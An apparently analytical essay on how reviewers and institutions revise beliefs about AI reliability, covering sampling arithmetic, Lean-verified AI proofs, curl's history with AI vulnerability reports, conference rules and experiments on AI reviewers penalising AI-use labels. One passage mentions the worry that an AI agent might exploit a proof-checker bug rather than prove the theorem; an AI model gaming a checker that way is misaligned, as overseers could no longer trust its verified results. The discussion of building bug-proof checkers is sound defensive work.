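Slow, independent studies can also still be useful after their numbers age. Julia Powles, a law professor, told Axios that without them, the only checks on AI development are inside the companies themselves. A reviewer who ignored every study of a superseded model would have to rely mostly on what companies publish about their own new ones. It makes more sense to look up which models a study tested and when, and then decide how much each finding depends on the model.

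### Judging by a weaker system

Reviewers who use AI in their own work get more recent evidence than journals can offer, but it may come from weaker systems than the ones authors use. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes such a gap in First Proof's February round. The two commercially available models that the organisers tested did poorly, while Aletheia, Google DeepMind's own agent, solved six of the same ten problems. Even Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, was surprised by how well the AI developers' systems did.

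A mathematician who tried the February questions on a paid subscription would have had good first-hand evidence about the models in that subscription, but almost none about Aletheia. We don't know how many reviewers judge AI research from their own experience with public models. Doing so isn't always a mistake. If most authors use the same models as the reviewer, the reviewer's experience is a fair guide to the submission pool.

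### Reading a random sample

The direct remedy for selective feedback is to check some AI submissions at random, whatever the reviewer believes about them. If 100 arrive each month, a reviewer can use random numbers to pick five. The reviewer has to pick them before seeing the titles or authors, so that the choice doesn't favour promising papers.

How many checks the reviewer needs depends on the question. To estimate an error rate $e$ to within a margin $m$ at the 95% level takes about

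$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e\,(1-e)}{m^2}$$

checks. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 61.

| Margin, in points | Checks needed if the error rate is 20% | Time at five checks a month | Checks needed if the error rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 3 months | 24 |
| 10 | 61 | 1 year | 96 |
| 5 | 246 | 4 years | 384 |

A year is too long to spend collecting checks on AI, because the first would be out of date before the last came in. If ten reviewers each checked six papers from the same pool and shared all the results, good and bad, they would have 60 checks within about a month. A reviewer who cares only about one month's 100 submissions, and not about the systems that produced them, needs about 38 checks instead of 61, because each check also settles one of the 100 cases.

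A reviewer who wants separate error rate estimates for proofs and experiments, or for two models, needs a sample of this size for each.

Escaping the trap takes much less precision. The sceptic needs only enough evidence to raise their estimate above 30%, after which they start reading AI papers again and learn from those. Suppose they have checked 40 results in the past, found eight sound, and give those checks full weight. If 80% of current results are sound, eight typical new checks bring the estimate to 30%, which takes less than two months. With 400 old checks in the same proportion, it would take 80 new ones, or 16 months. A reviewer with that many old checks should give them less weight or test directly for a sudden change, for which five random checks can be enough.

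Sometimes a lucky run lifts the estimate above 30% when nothing has improved. That mistake does fairly little harm, because the reviewer then reads more AI papers and the failures soon bring the estimate back down.

### Whether the sample is worth the reviewer's time

Checking papers that will probably turn out to be wrong takes time. Denrell and March warn that protections against rejecting good options too early also make people persist with bad ones. A random sample limits this checking to a fixed share of the work.

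The 30% rule allows a rough estimate of the effort lost to sampling. If a paper with a 30% chance of being sound is just worth reading, the reviewer must value a sound paper at 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times the effort of reading one. If only 20% of results are still sound, five checks a month take five readings and turn up one sound paper on average, worth 3.3 readings, for a net loss of about 1.7 readings a month.

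If 80% of AI papers are now sound, each additional one the reviewer reads is worth 0.8 × 3.3, or 2.7 readings, and takes one reading. The net gain of 1.7 readings from a single additional paper makes up for a month of sampling in which nothing had changed. On these assumptions, sampling seems well worth the effort, at least in a field where models improve every few months.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that a check takes no longer than an ordinary reading. If a check takes three times as long, the monthly time spent checking rises to the equivalent of 11.7 readings, and the reviewer needs seven additional papers to recover it. A proper check can take far more work than that. In June, First Proof brought in 30 specialists to grade 39 answers.

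Quick readings are a poor substitute, because they let some flawed work through. Suppose that 90% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones pass a quick reading, as in the earlier examples. If $s$ is the share of sound papers, the share that passes is

$$r = 0.9s + 0.3(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{r - 0.3}{0.6}$$

An error of 6 points in the pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in the estimate of sound work. When 80% of papers are sound, the reviewer would need about 183 quick readings to match 61 thorough checks, so quick readings save time only if each takes less than a third as long as a thorough check. The reviewer would also have to know the 90% and 30% figures in advance.

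A reviewer can also vary the sample size, for example by checking ten papers in the months after a major model release and two in quieter periods. A reviewer who stopped sampling after a run of bad results would again miss any evidence that AI reliability had improved.

### Checks that don't depend on the author

For some work, a reviewer can avoid most of this by using a check so strong that the author's record hardly matters. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

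No referee could have read it. Any sensible prior for a claimed proof of this conjecture was also very low, because so many earlier claims had failed. Yet one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of checked mathematics.)

The certification had four parts. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers went through an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't run.

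A proof checker is a fairly small program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. Rubinstein used Claude to run these checks, but this isn't circular because the checkers determined the results, and anyone can repeat the runs with the published scripts.

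Such a check can overcome even a very low prior. For example, a reviewer might give a claimed proof a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound, then run a checker that accepts every sound proof and wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 10,000. If the checker accepts the proof, the reviewer should be 91% sure that it is sound. If a second checker with the same error rate and independent errors also accepts it, the reviewer should be 99.999% sure.

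The faults do have to be unrelated, and checkers are software, so they can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's official checker and others during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. In response, Breitner built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

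This kind of evidence is becoming available for ordinary papers. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own results in Lean. A sceptical referee could ask for such a verification, and the author would do most of the work.

### What a computer check leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement is the one the author meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting all three numbers to zero gives a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made a theorem easier than intended could pass every check.

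In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that a computer had checked the main result. Lean code is still some evidence that a paper is reliable, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew from the collection had none.

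The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect, because Mathlib already contained the statement. The company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A reviewer's prior about AI reliability still matters there, but it now applies to the definitions rather than the proof.

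A proof checker also can't establish whether a result matters. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's agents produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to do the same by hand, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true. Avigad similarly calls an AI company's formal proof of a known sphere-packing theorem "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted the theorem. The human team had wanted to understand the result better and build a library for later work.

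ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis very likely correct but says that no human understands it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still takes 13 hypotheses as given. A referee can therefore accept that an AI proof is correct and still mark the paper down as unimportant or unreadable, and no computer check will show whether that judgement is fair.

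Most research outside mathematics has no check as strong as Lean. A reviewer can rerun an AI agent's code and confirm that it produces the reported number, but that doesn't show that the experiment was a fair test or that the agent reported all its runs. For such work, thoroughly checking a random sample remains the better way to find out how far to trust it.

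## How institutions revise their rules: the curl project and others

Institutions often turn a belief about AI reliability into a rule, and the rule can stay in force after the people who made it have changed their minds. One reviewer can revise a prior after reading a few good papers, but the people who run a conference or software project have to agree that something has changed and then rewrite the procedures, usually while more submissions arrive.

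The curl project is an unusually well-dated example, because Daniel Stenberg has described its security reports in blog posts and a weekly letter throughout.

### From invented reports to real ones

In May 2025, Stenberg began requiring everyone who reported a security flaw in curl to say whether they had used AI. The project also started immediately banning people who submitted "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Stenberg said that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI's help.

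In *Death by a thousand slops*, published in July, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of the year's submissions were slop and about 5% were real vulnerabilities. The share of real vulnerabilities had been around 15% in 2024. curl was receiving only about two reports a week, so the 5% represents roughly three vulnerabilities in 54 reports. The 95% Wilson interval is 2% to 15%, so chance could account for some of the fall.

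The slop that the project recognised can't explain the whole fall either. If a fifth of the reports were slop and the rest were as good as in 2024, about 12% would still have been real. Stenberg says the project was also getting more bad reports that looked human, though it often suspected AI had written them, and these probably account for the difference. So even at the worst point, nobody knew the error rate of AI reports.

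The curl team gave itself until the end of 2025 to decide what to do. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of January 16, 2026. The bounty ended on January 31, after paying out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The project also left HackerOne, the platform where it had received reports.

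The curl project went back to HackerOne in March, still without paying bounties, because GitHub had not worked well enough as a replacement. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had stopped being a problem since the return. Confirmed vulnerabilities were back at 15–16% of reports, at or above the 2024 level. Reports were coming in about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all of them involved AI. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg dated the start of this period to "maybe at some point in March".

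Skilled people had been using AI to find real bugs in curl for some time before the project ended its bug bounty. When the project announced that decision, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to a news story quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. He estimated that by May 2026, AI code analysers such as AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The project closed the bounty because of the overall mix of submissions, even though the best AI tools were already useful to its maintainers.

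### False reports and overrated ones

A vulnerability report makes two claims: that the code has a fault and that an attacker could exploit it. Many reports are right about the fault but wrong about the danger, and the curl maintainers call these "just a bug". The confirmation rate of 15–16% in the good period therefore does not mean that the other 84% or so of reports were wrong about the code.

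Three batches of AI findings from 2026 allow a comparison of the two error rates. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl's code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team accepted one and classed another as a bug but not a vulnerability. It rejected the other three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

In August, the security company AISLE sent the curl team 29 findings within about a day of Stenberg posting that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more. The team published six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities, each with a public identifier called a CVE, as Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. By AISLE's account, one finding was false and the rest were real but minor bugs. The company has an interest in these figures, but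 *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) also calls its findings "detailed and accurate" and credits it with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year.

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining claim was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

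| Findings | Total | Vulnerabilities | Just bugs | No real fault | Error rate if "wrong" means not a vulnerability | Error rate if "wrong" means no real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 80% | 60% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 79% | 3% |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 89% | 9% |

By the first definition, the three batches look almost equally bad. By the second, nearly all of AISLE's and OSS-Scanner's findings were sound, but most of those on the short Mythos list were not. A maintainer looking for bugs to fix should use the last column, while someone deciding whether to alert the public before the team has checked a report should use the second-to-last.

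The first error rate can also rise even if the reports stay the same. By November the curl team had raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so earlier in the year it might have confirmed some of those 36 bugs as vulnerabilities. The drop from 15–16% in April to 11% in this batch is therefore weak evidence that AI reports got worse.

A poor average also doesn't rule out an important finding. In September, OSS-Scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project rated it high severity, its first such rating since 2023, and Stenberg called it one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. A maintainer who had judged Anthropic's tools by the single minor flaw from May would not have expected it.

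According to Stenberg's November post, about 43% of all vulnerability reports in 2026 described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. If another 15–16% described vulnerabilities, roughly 40% described no fault that the project recognised. Some of these may have been duplicates or complaints about documented behaviour. Invented reports have nearly stopped, but a reviewer can't conclude from this that nearly every report is right.

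### How long each revision took

The maintainers noticed the improvement within weeks. In his weekly letter on March 13, Stenberg wrote that slop "may" have dropped but that it was far too early to draw conclusions. By April 3, he was describing less slop and many really good reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his April 18 letter, he declared that the time of large amounts of slop was over. If the change happened in March, the maintainers took about three to seven weeks to become sure of it.

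They could learn this quickly because they kept reading reports after they stopped paying for them, and so avoided selective feedback.

The rules changed more slowly. More than eight months passed between curl's first measures against slop in May 2025 and the end of the bounty. The slop then lasted at most another two months, which nobody could have known in January. curl kept the bounty closed after the quality of reports recovered. It had returned to HackerOne before it knew that the reports were better, so it was not responding to the new error rate.

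Outsiders were even slower to update. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* initially reported that curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub. The site corrected this on May 19, about two months after curl had returned to HackerOne, and added that curl's reports had improved. In late October, Stenberg described curl users who still held the old belief roughly seven months after the change. His description is an impression, not a survey, and seven months is a minimum because the belief had not yet gone away.

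The users had an outdated view of how common slop was, though it had not disappeared. In his August 14 letter, Stenberg described a new case in which a reporter seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI". The project banned the reporter.

### Better tools or the end of payment

Stenberg attributes the improvement to better AI tools. When someone on Mastodon asked what the project had changed, he replied that it had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". He also wrote on LinkedIn that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that would explain the improvement, the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen reported.

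The project had changed something, however. It had stopped paying for reports a month or two earlier, precisely to discourage careless ones.

The number of real findings helps to separate the two explanations. In April, the project received a report every 20 hours on average, or 8.4 a week. At a confirmation rate of 15.5%, that is 1.3 real vulnerabilities a week. In 2025, it received 4.2 reports a week, and if 5% of those were real, it got about one real vulnerability every five weeks. On these figures, the rate of real findings grew about sixfold.

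Driving away careless reporters can raise the share of good reports, but not their number. If that had been the only change, the total would have had to fall to about 1.4 reports a week for the share to reach 15.5%. Instead, the total doubled. Better tools, or more skilled people using them, must account for most of the new findings.

The experience of other projects counts against the end of payment as the main reason the invented reports stopped. Maintainers from 28 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend when Stenberg asked on Mastodon. Many projects with this experience don't use HackerOne. A project that never paid for reports, or whose payments hadn't changed, can't have improved because it stopped paying. And if curl's decision to stop paying had only sent careless reporters elsewhere, other projects should have received more slop.

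Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and the published list doesn't show which projects paid for reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared source of payment for people who find flaws in open-source software, did pause its payouts that spring. But Stenberg's letter of April 11 suggests that the surge in better reports contributed to the pause, in which case the pause can't have caused the surge.

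GitHub's experience suggests the opposite. The company kept its reporting programme open, and in May 2026 it was still receiving many reports that lacked a working demonstration or described attacks that proved unworkable when examined, according to Help Net Security. Its reporters had access to the same AI models as curl's. GitHub also differs from curl in that much of its service runs on code outsiders can't read, which makes it harder for them to check a finding before sending it.

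Better tools probably account for most of the improvement in the reports curl receives, and ending payment probably helped. A programme that still pays may therefore have good reason to expect more careless reports than curl now gets. The project could learn more about the effect of payment by offering rewards in randomly chosen months and comparing the reports with those from other months.

### When accurate reports are still too many

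A restriction on submissions can be justified even if the belief that first prompted it is out of date. In July 2025, each curl report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between 30 minutes and three hours each. Suppose a report takes $h$ hours of work in total, $\lambda$ reports arrive each week and a share $c$ of them are real vulnerabilities. Then

$$\text{hours per week} = \lambda h, \qquad \text{hours per real vulnerability} = \frac{h}{c}$$

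If each report takes 3.5 hours to review ($h$), the team spent 70 hours per real vulnerability when 5% of reports were valid and 23 hours when 15.5% were. An hour of review therefore found three times as many vulnerabilities. The weekly workload still rose, from 7 hours at two reports a week to 29 hours at April's pace. In late October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's letter of October 24. At that pace the team would need 245 hours a week, or six people working full time, and several of its members can spare only a few hours.

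This probably understates the load, because better reports take longer to assess. A report about an invented function is easy to dismiss once someone looks for the function in the code. Stenberg (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue in slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000.

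The curl project later changed its rules in response to this load. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, whoever or whatever had found the flaw. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the number of reports and accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. In response to a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, not all of them good, the project also limited every contributor to two open changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

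Other projects have similar problems. At QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, bug reports began rising sharply in about March. In June the project moved security reports from a volunteer's email address to its ordinary bug tracker, with a confidential setting. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes one person filing 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes, and a separate report of nearly 4,000 words about a problem that may not be serious.

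QEMU also differs from curl in that, according to Bennée, slop has become harder to identify and maintainers have had to debate how much effort to spend on suspicious reports in case some are real. Accurate reports don't always help either, because nearly half of the open confidential issues are in code without active maintainers, and probably nobody will fix them. QEMU still allows AI reports but asks people to disclose the AI's role, shorten the text and propose a fix.

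The main complaint at the Linux kernel is duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people keep finding the same bugs with the same tools. If ten people send the same correct report, nine of the reports are useless even though none of them contains an error.

Duplicate discoveries have made another common rule out of date. People who report a flaw usually keep it secret until the developers have fixed it. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy software, said in the discussion Elektroniktidningen used as its source that projects are giving up such embargoes for flaws that widely available tools can find, since somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day. The usefulness of an embargo depends on discoveries being rare, not on whether AI reports are accurate.

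GitHub now requires people to check AI-assisted findings before submitting them and to include a working demonstration of the harm. This shifts more of the work to the sender and requires the same proof whatever the AI's reputation. Strict handling also burdens good reporters. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, told Help Net Security's readers that legitimate reports face much longer waits, and may stop sending research to programmes that can't tell established reporters from unknown ones.

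Companies can also filter findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Rules at research conferences

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission is public, names its authors, and must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

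None of these rules depends on AI proofs being wrong. If every AI proof were correct, people could submit even more papers they didn't understand, and the committee's argument would be stronger. The video makes authors accountable for the work, and the cap limits volume. The cap can't have reduced the total by much, since the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, against about 800 for the two previous editions.

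ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires papers for its 2027 edition to include a section on the use of AI. A disclosure rule like this is easiest to defend on grounds of accountability, since readers can reasonably want to know who or what did the work, however often AI makes mistakes. The rule doesn't require reviewers to mark down papers that used AI, but reviewers with outdated beliefs about AI's reliability could use the disclosure to do so.

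The label will also become less informative as AI use spreads. By October, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, so a yes-or-no question like the one from May 2025 could no longer separate good reports from bad. An AI-use section will stay useful longer if it names the model and the checks the authors ran.

| Rule | Main reason | Would a lower AI error rate remove the reason? | End date |
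|---|---|---|---|
| curl's AI question and instant bans | Error rate | Largely | Open-ended |
| End of curl's bounty | Error rate and volume | Partly | Open-ended |
| curl's July pause | Volume | No | August 3, 2026 |
| curl's public reporting of minor flaws | Volume | No | Open-ended |
| QEMU's new reporting route | Volume | No | Open-ended |
| GitHub's demand for a demonstration | Unproven claims | Partly | Open-ended |
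| STOC's cap and videos | Volume and accountability | No | 2027 edition |
| ICLR's AI-use section | Probably accountability | No | 2027 edition |

The conference rules come up for renewal because each edition needs its own call for papers, but a new committee can copy last year's text without properly reviewing it. STOC's committee has at least called its rules experimental, which should make it easier to drop any that fail.

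### Expiry dates and retests

The July pause is the only curl rule with a fixed end. Stenberg (2026) announced in advance, in *curl summer of bliss*, that reporting would resume at 9 a.m. on August 3. The maintainers had feared that a large number of saved-up reports would arrive at once, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's letter of August 8. If the pause had been open-ended, the maintainers could have extended it because of that fear.

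A rule based on an error rate could work the same way. It would state the rate, the kind of work and the date of the evidence, and it would lapse unless a new check supported it. Rules based on workload need a review of the workload instead. A new AI model is no reason to drop a rule about accountability.

A small retest can detect a large change. Suppose a project wants to know whether its confirmation rate has risen from 5% to 15.5%, and looks for at least five real vulnerabilities among 40 reports. If the rate is still 5%, it will find that many by chance about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 15.5%, it will find them about 76% of the time. At two reports a week, collecting 40 reports takes 20 weeks. At April's pace it took 33 days, which is consistent with the few weeks curl's maintainers needed to change their minds.

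Assessing 40 reports at 3.5 hours each takes 140 hours. This adds no work for curl, which reads every report anyway. An institution that had banned AI work would have to spend 140 extra hours, or check a smaller random sample and accept a less certain answer.

Infrequent reviews leave outdated rules in place. If error rates can change at any time and an institution reviews its rule every $T$ months, the rule will be out of date for an average of $T/2$ months before anyone looks at it, which is six months for an annual conference and six weeks for a quarterly review. But more frequent changes are harder on authors, who may have begun work under the old rule. A conference can hardly change its requirements between the deadline and the decisions.

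The release of a major new model is a poor trigger for retesting if it is the only one. Many people keep using their old tools for a while, so the submission pool changes later than the best model does. Error rates can also change without a new model. AISLE made important improvements to its system in late summer 2026, and a project watching only for releases from OpenAI or Anthropic would have missed them. A quarterly check of incoming submissions would catch both kinds of change, and an institution could add another check a month or two after a major release.

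Automatic expiry could also end a useful rule because nobody had time to renew it, which could easily happen in an overloaded volunteer project. Whether a rule expires by default should depend on whether losing it too early or keeping it too long would do more harm. A ban on AI submissions could lapse unless somebody renews it, while a rule that keeps severe vulnerabilities private until the developers fix them should continue unless somebody repeals it.

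Requirements for evidence go out of date more slowly than rules about AI. A demonstration that triggers a bug is good evidence that the bug exists, whether one in ten AI reports is right or nine in ten are, but it doesn't show whether the bug is a vulnerability. The OSS-Scanner findings came with programs meant to reproduce the bugs, and the curl team still had to work out that 40 of the 45 findings were not vulnerabilities.

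## What experiments with AI labels show about reviewers' discounts

Under ICLR's new disclosure rule, reviewers learn how much of a paper AI produced, and some may mark the paper down for that alone. To measure this discount, researchers randomly assign readers to see the same work with an AI label, a human label or no label. Any difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck must then come from the label.

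### Why comparing different papers isn't enough

Reviewers may give AI papers lower scores because the papers are worse. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a language model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who wrote without AI gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10 and other papers 5.12.

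This study observed reviews without varying a label, so the gap of almost one point doesn't measure a discount. Among accepted papers, the averages were nearly equal, at 6.48 for AI-assisted papers and 6.47 for the others.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to compare papers of similar quality. They used one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and looked at the scores in the remaining reviews. Among papers that the chosen review had rated 3 or lower, human reviewers scored the AI-assisted ones about one point lower than the others. Among papers it had rated 8 or higher, there was hardly any gap.

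This looks as if reviewers penalise AI text only in weak papers, but other explanations fit too. A single review is a rough measure of quality. If AI-assisted papers are worse on average, those that got a 3 probably deserved it more often than other papers with a 3, some of which had an unusually harsh reviewer.

The method could also miss a real discount. Suppose an AI-assisted paper deserves a 10, but every reviewer notices the AI text and gives the paper an 8. The analysis would match it with human-written papers that deserve an 8 and show no gap. The result for strong papers therefore doesn't show that reviewers treat good AI-assisted work fairly. It also comes from only 29 AI-assisted papers.

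### Six AI reviewers and 150 submissions

Leysen and colleagues avoided these problems by taking 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changing only the section on AI use. They wrote six statements, ranging from no AI, through help with writing, code or research, to work done mostly or entirely by AI. According to the "agent" statement, AI had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text, and the authors had reviewed each step. According to the "AI author" statement, AI had done everything. Three more versions of the agent statement each named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, making nine statements in total.

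The reviewers were six AI models. Five were language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon from Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Each model gave two reviews of every version it received. The language models did this in two ways, once giving only ratings and once writing a full review first. Sonnet and Argon saw only four of the nine statements, to save money. The experiment produced 23,652 reviews between October 23 and November 5, 2026.

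The researchers detected no penalty for AI help with writing, code or research. On a scale from 0 to 10, average ratings were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than under the "no AI" statement. A small penalty is still possible, but none of the 95% intervals included one larger than 0.21 points.

The statements that gave AI a larger role did lower ratings. This table shows the average change from the "no AI" statement, in points.

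| Reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after writing a review | AI author, rating only | AI author, after writing a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
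| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer significantly penalised the AI author, but only Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the agent. All five language models penalised the agent less when they had to write a review first, and Flash's penalty for the AI author fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. Writing about the paper may have made the models' scores depend more on its content and less on the label.

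The AI author statement was also the only statement of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content. A reviewer might have marked the paper down because nobody took responsibility for it, whatever they thought of AI's reliability. Leysen and colleagues tested only one wording for each level of AI use, so they can't tell which part of a statement caused its penalty.

### How a small penalty can reject a paper

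An average drop of only a tenth or a fifth of a point can hide large drops for a few papers. When Sonnet gave only ratings, it lowered its ratings for 20 of the 150 papers under the agent statement, raised two and left the other 128 unchanged.

To see how this could affect decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% are accepted, matching ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate. They then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement, while the others kept the "no AI" statement. Some accepted papers would have been rejected just from being reviewed a second time. Beyond that share, the agent statement removed 13% of Jev's accepted papers, and 18% of Sonnet's and 16% of Argon's when the language models gave only ratings. When they wrote a review first, the figures were 10% for Sonnet, which could be due to chance, and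 8% for Argon.

The effect also depends on how the conference uses the scores. It can use either Jev's most likely rating or the average of all the ratings, weighted by the probabilities Jev gives them. The average is much finer-grained, so many papers lie just above the cutoff and a small drop takes them below it. In the same reviews, the agent statement removed a further 13% of accepted papers with the most likely rating and a further 77% with the average.

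These figures apply when a single paper discloses an agent's work and the rest report no AI use. If every paper made the same disclosure and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. Real conferences also combine several reviews, and at ICLR an area chair makes a recommendation after reading them.

### Could AI reviewers have outdated beliefs?

An AI model learns mostly from text written before its release, and much of what people had written about AI research by 2025 described invented references and failed proofs. A model trained on that text might have the same low opinion of systems it knows nothing about. That opinion would be out of date from the day of the model's release, and reading more papers wouldn't correct it unless the developer retrained the model or somebody gave it newer evidence.

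*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In mid-2024, the researchers asked eight language models how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model gave the human higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. When the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, the average gap was close to zero.

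More favorable opinions of AI in newer training text could explain that shift, and Bo and colleagues name training data as a possible cause. But the newer models also reason better, and their developers may have trained them to work with other software. The experiment can't separate these causes.

The older models' stated opinions also poorly predicted their choices. When the researchers showed them ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet on either the human or the algorithm, most favoured the algorithm even when it had done worse. So a model that expresses little trust in AI won't necessarily mark down an AI paper.

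The results from ICLR papers don't fit the training explanation well. Under that explanation, newer models should penalise AI less, because they have probably learned from more recent text. But Argon, the newest of the three Google models, penalised the agent statement most. The models differ in many other ways, so training data may still have an effect, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

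### What human readers do

Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. The evidence about people comes from other kinds of work, some of it about trust in the author.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person or firm that used it. Their 13 experiments included more than 5,000 people (*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. A referee could think less of an author for using an AI agent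 but still give the paper the score it deserves.

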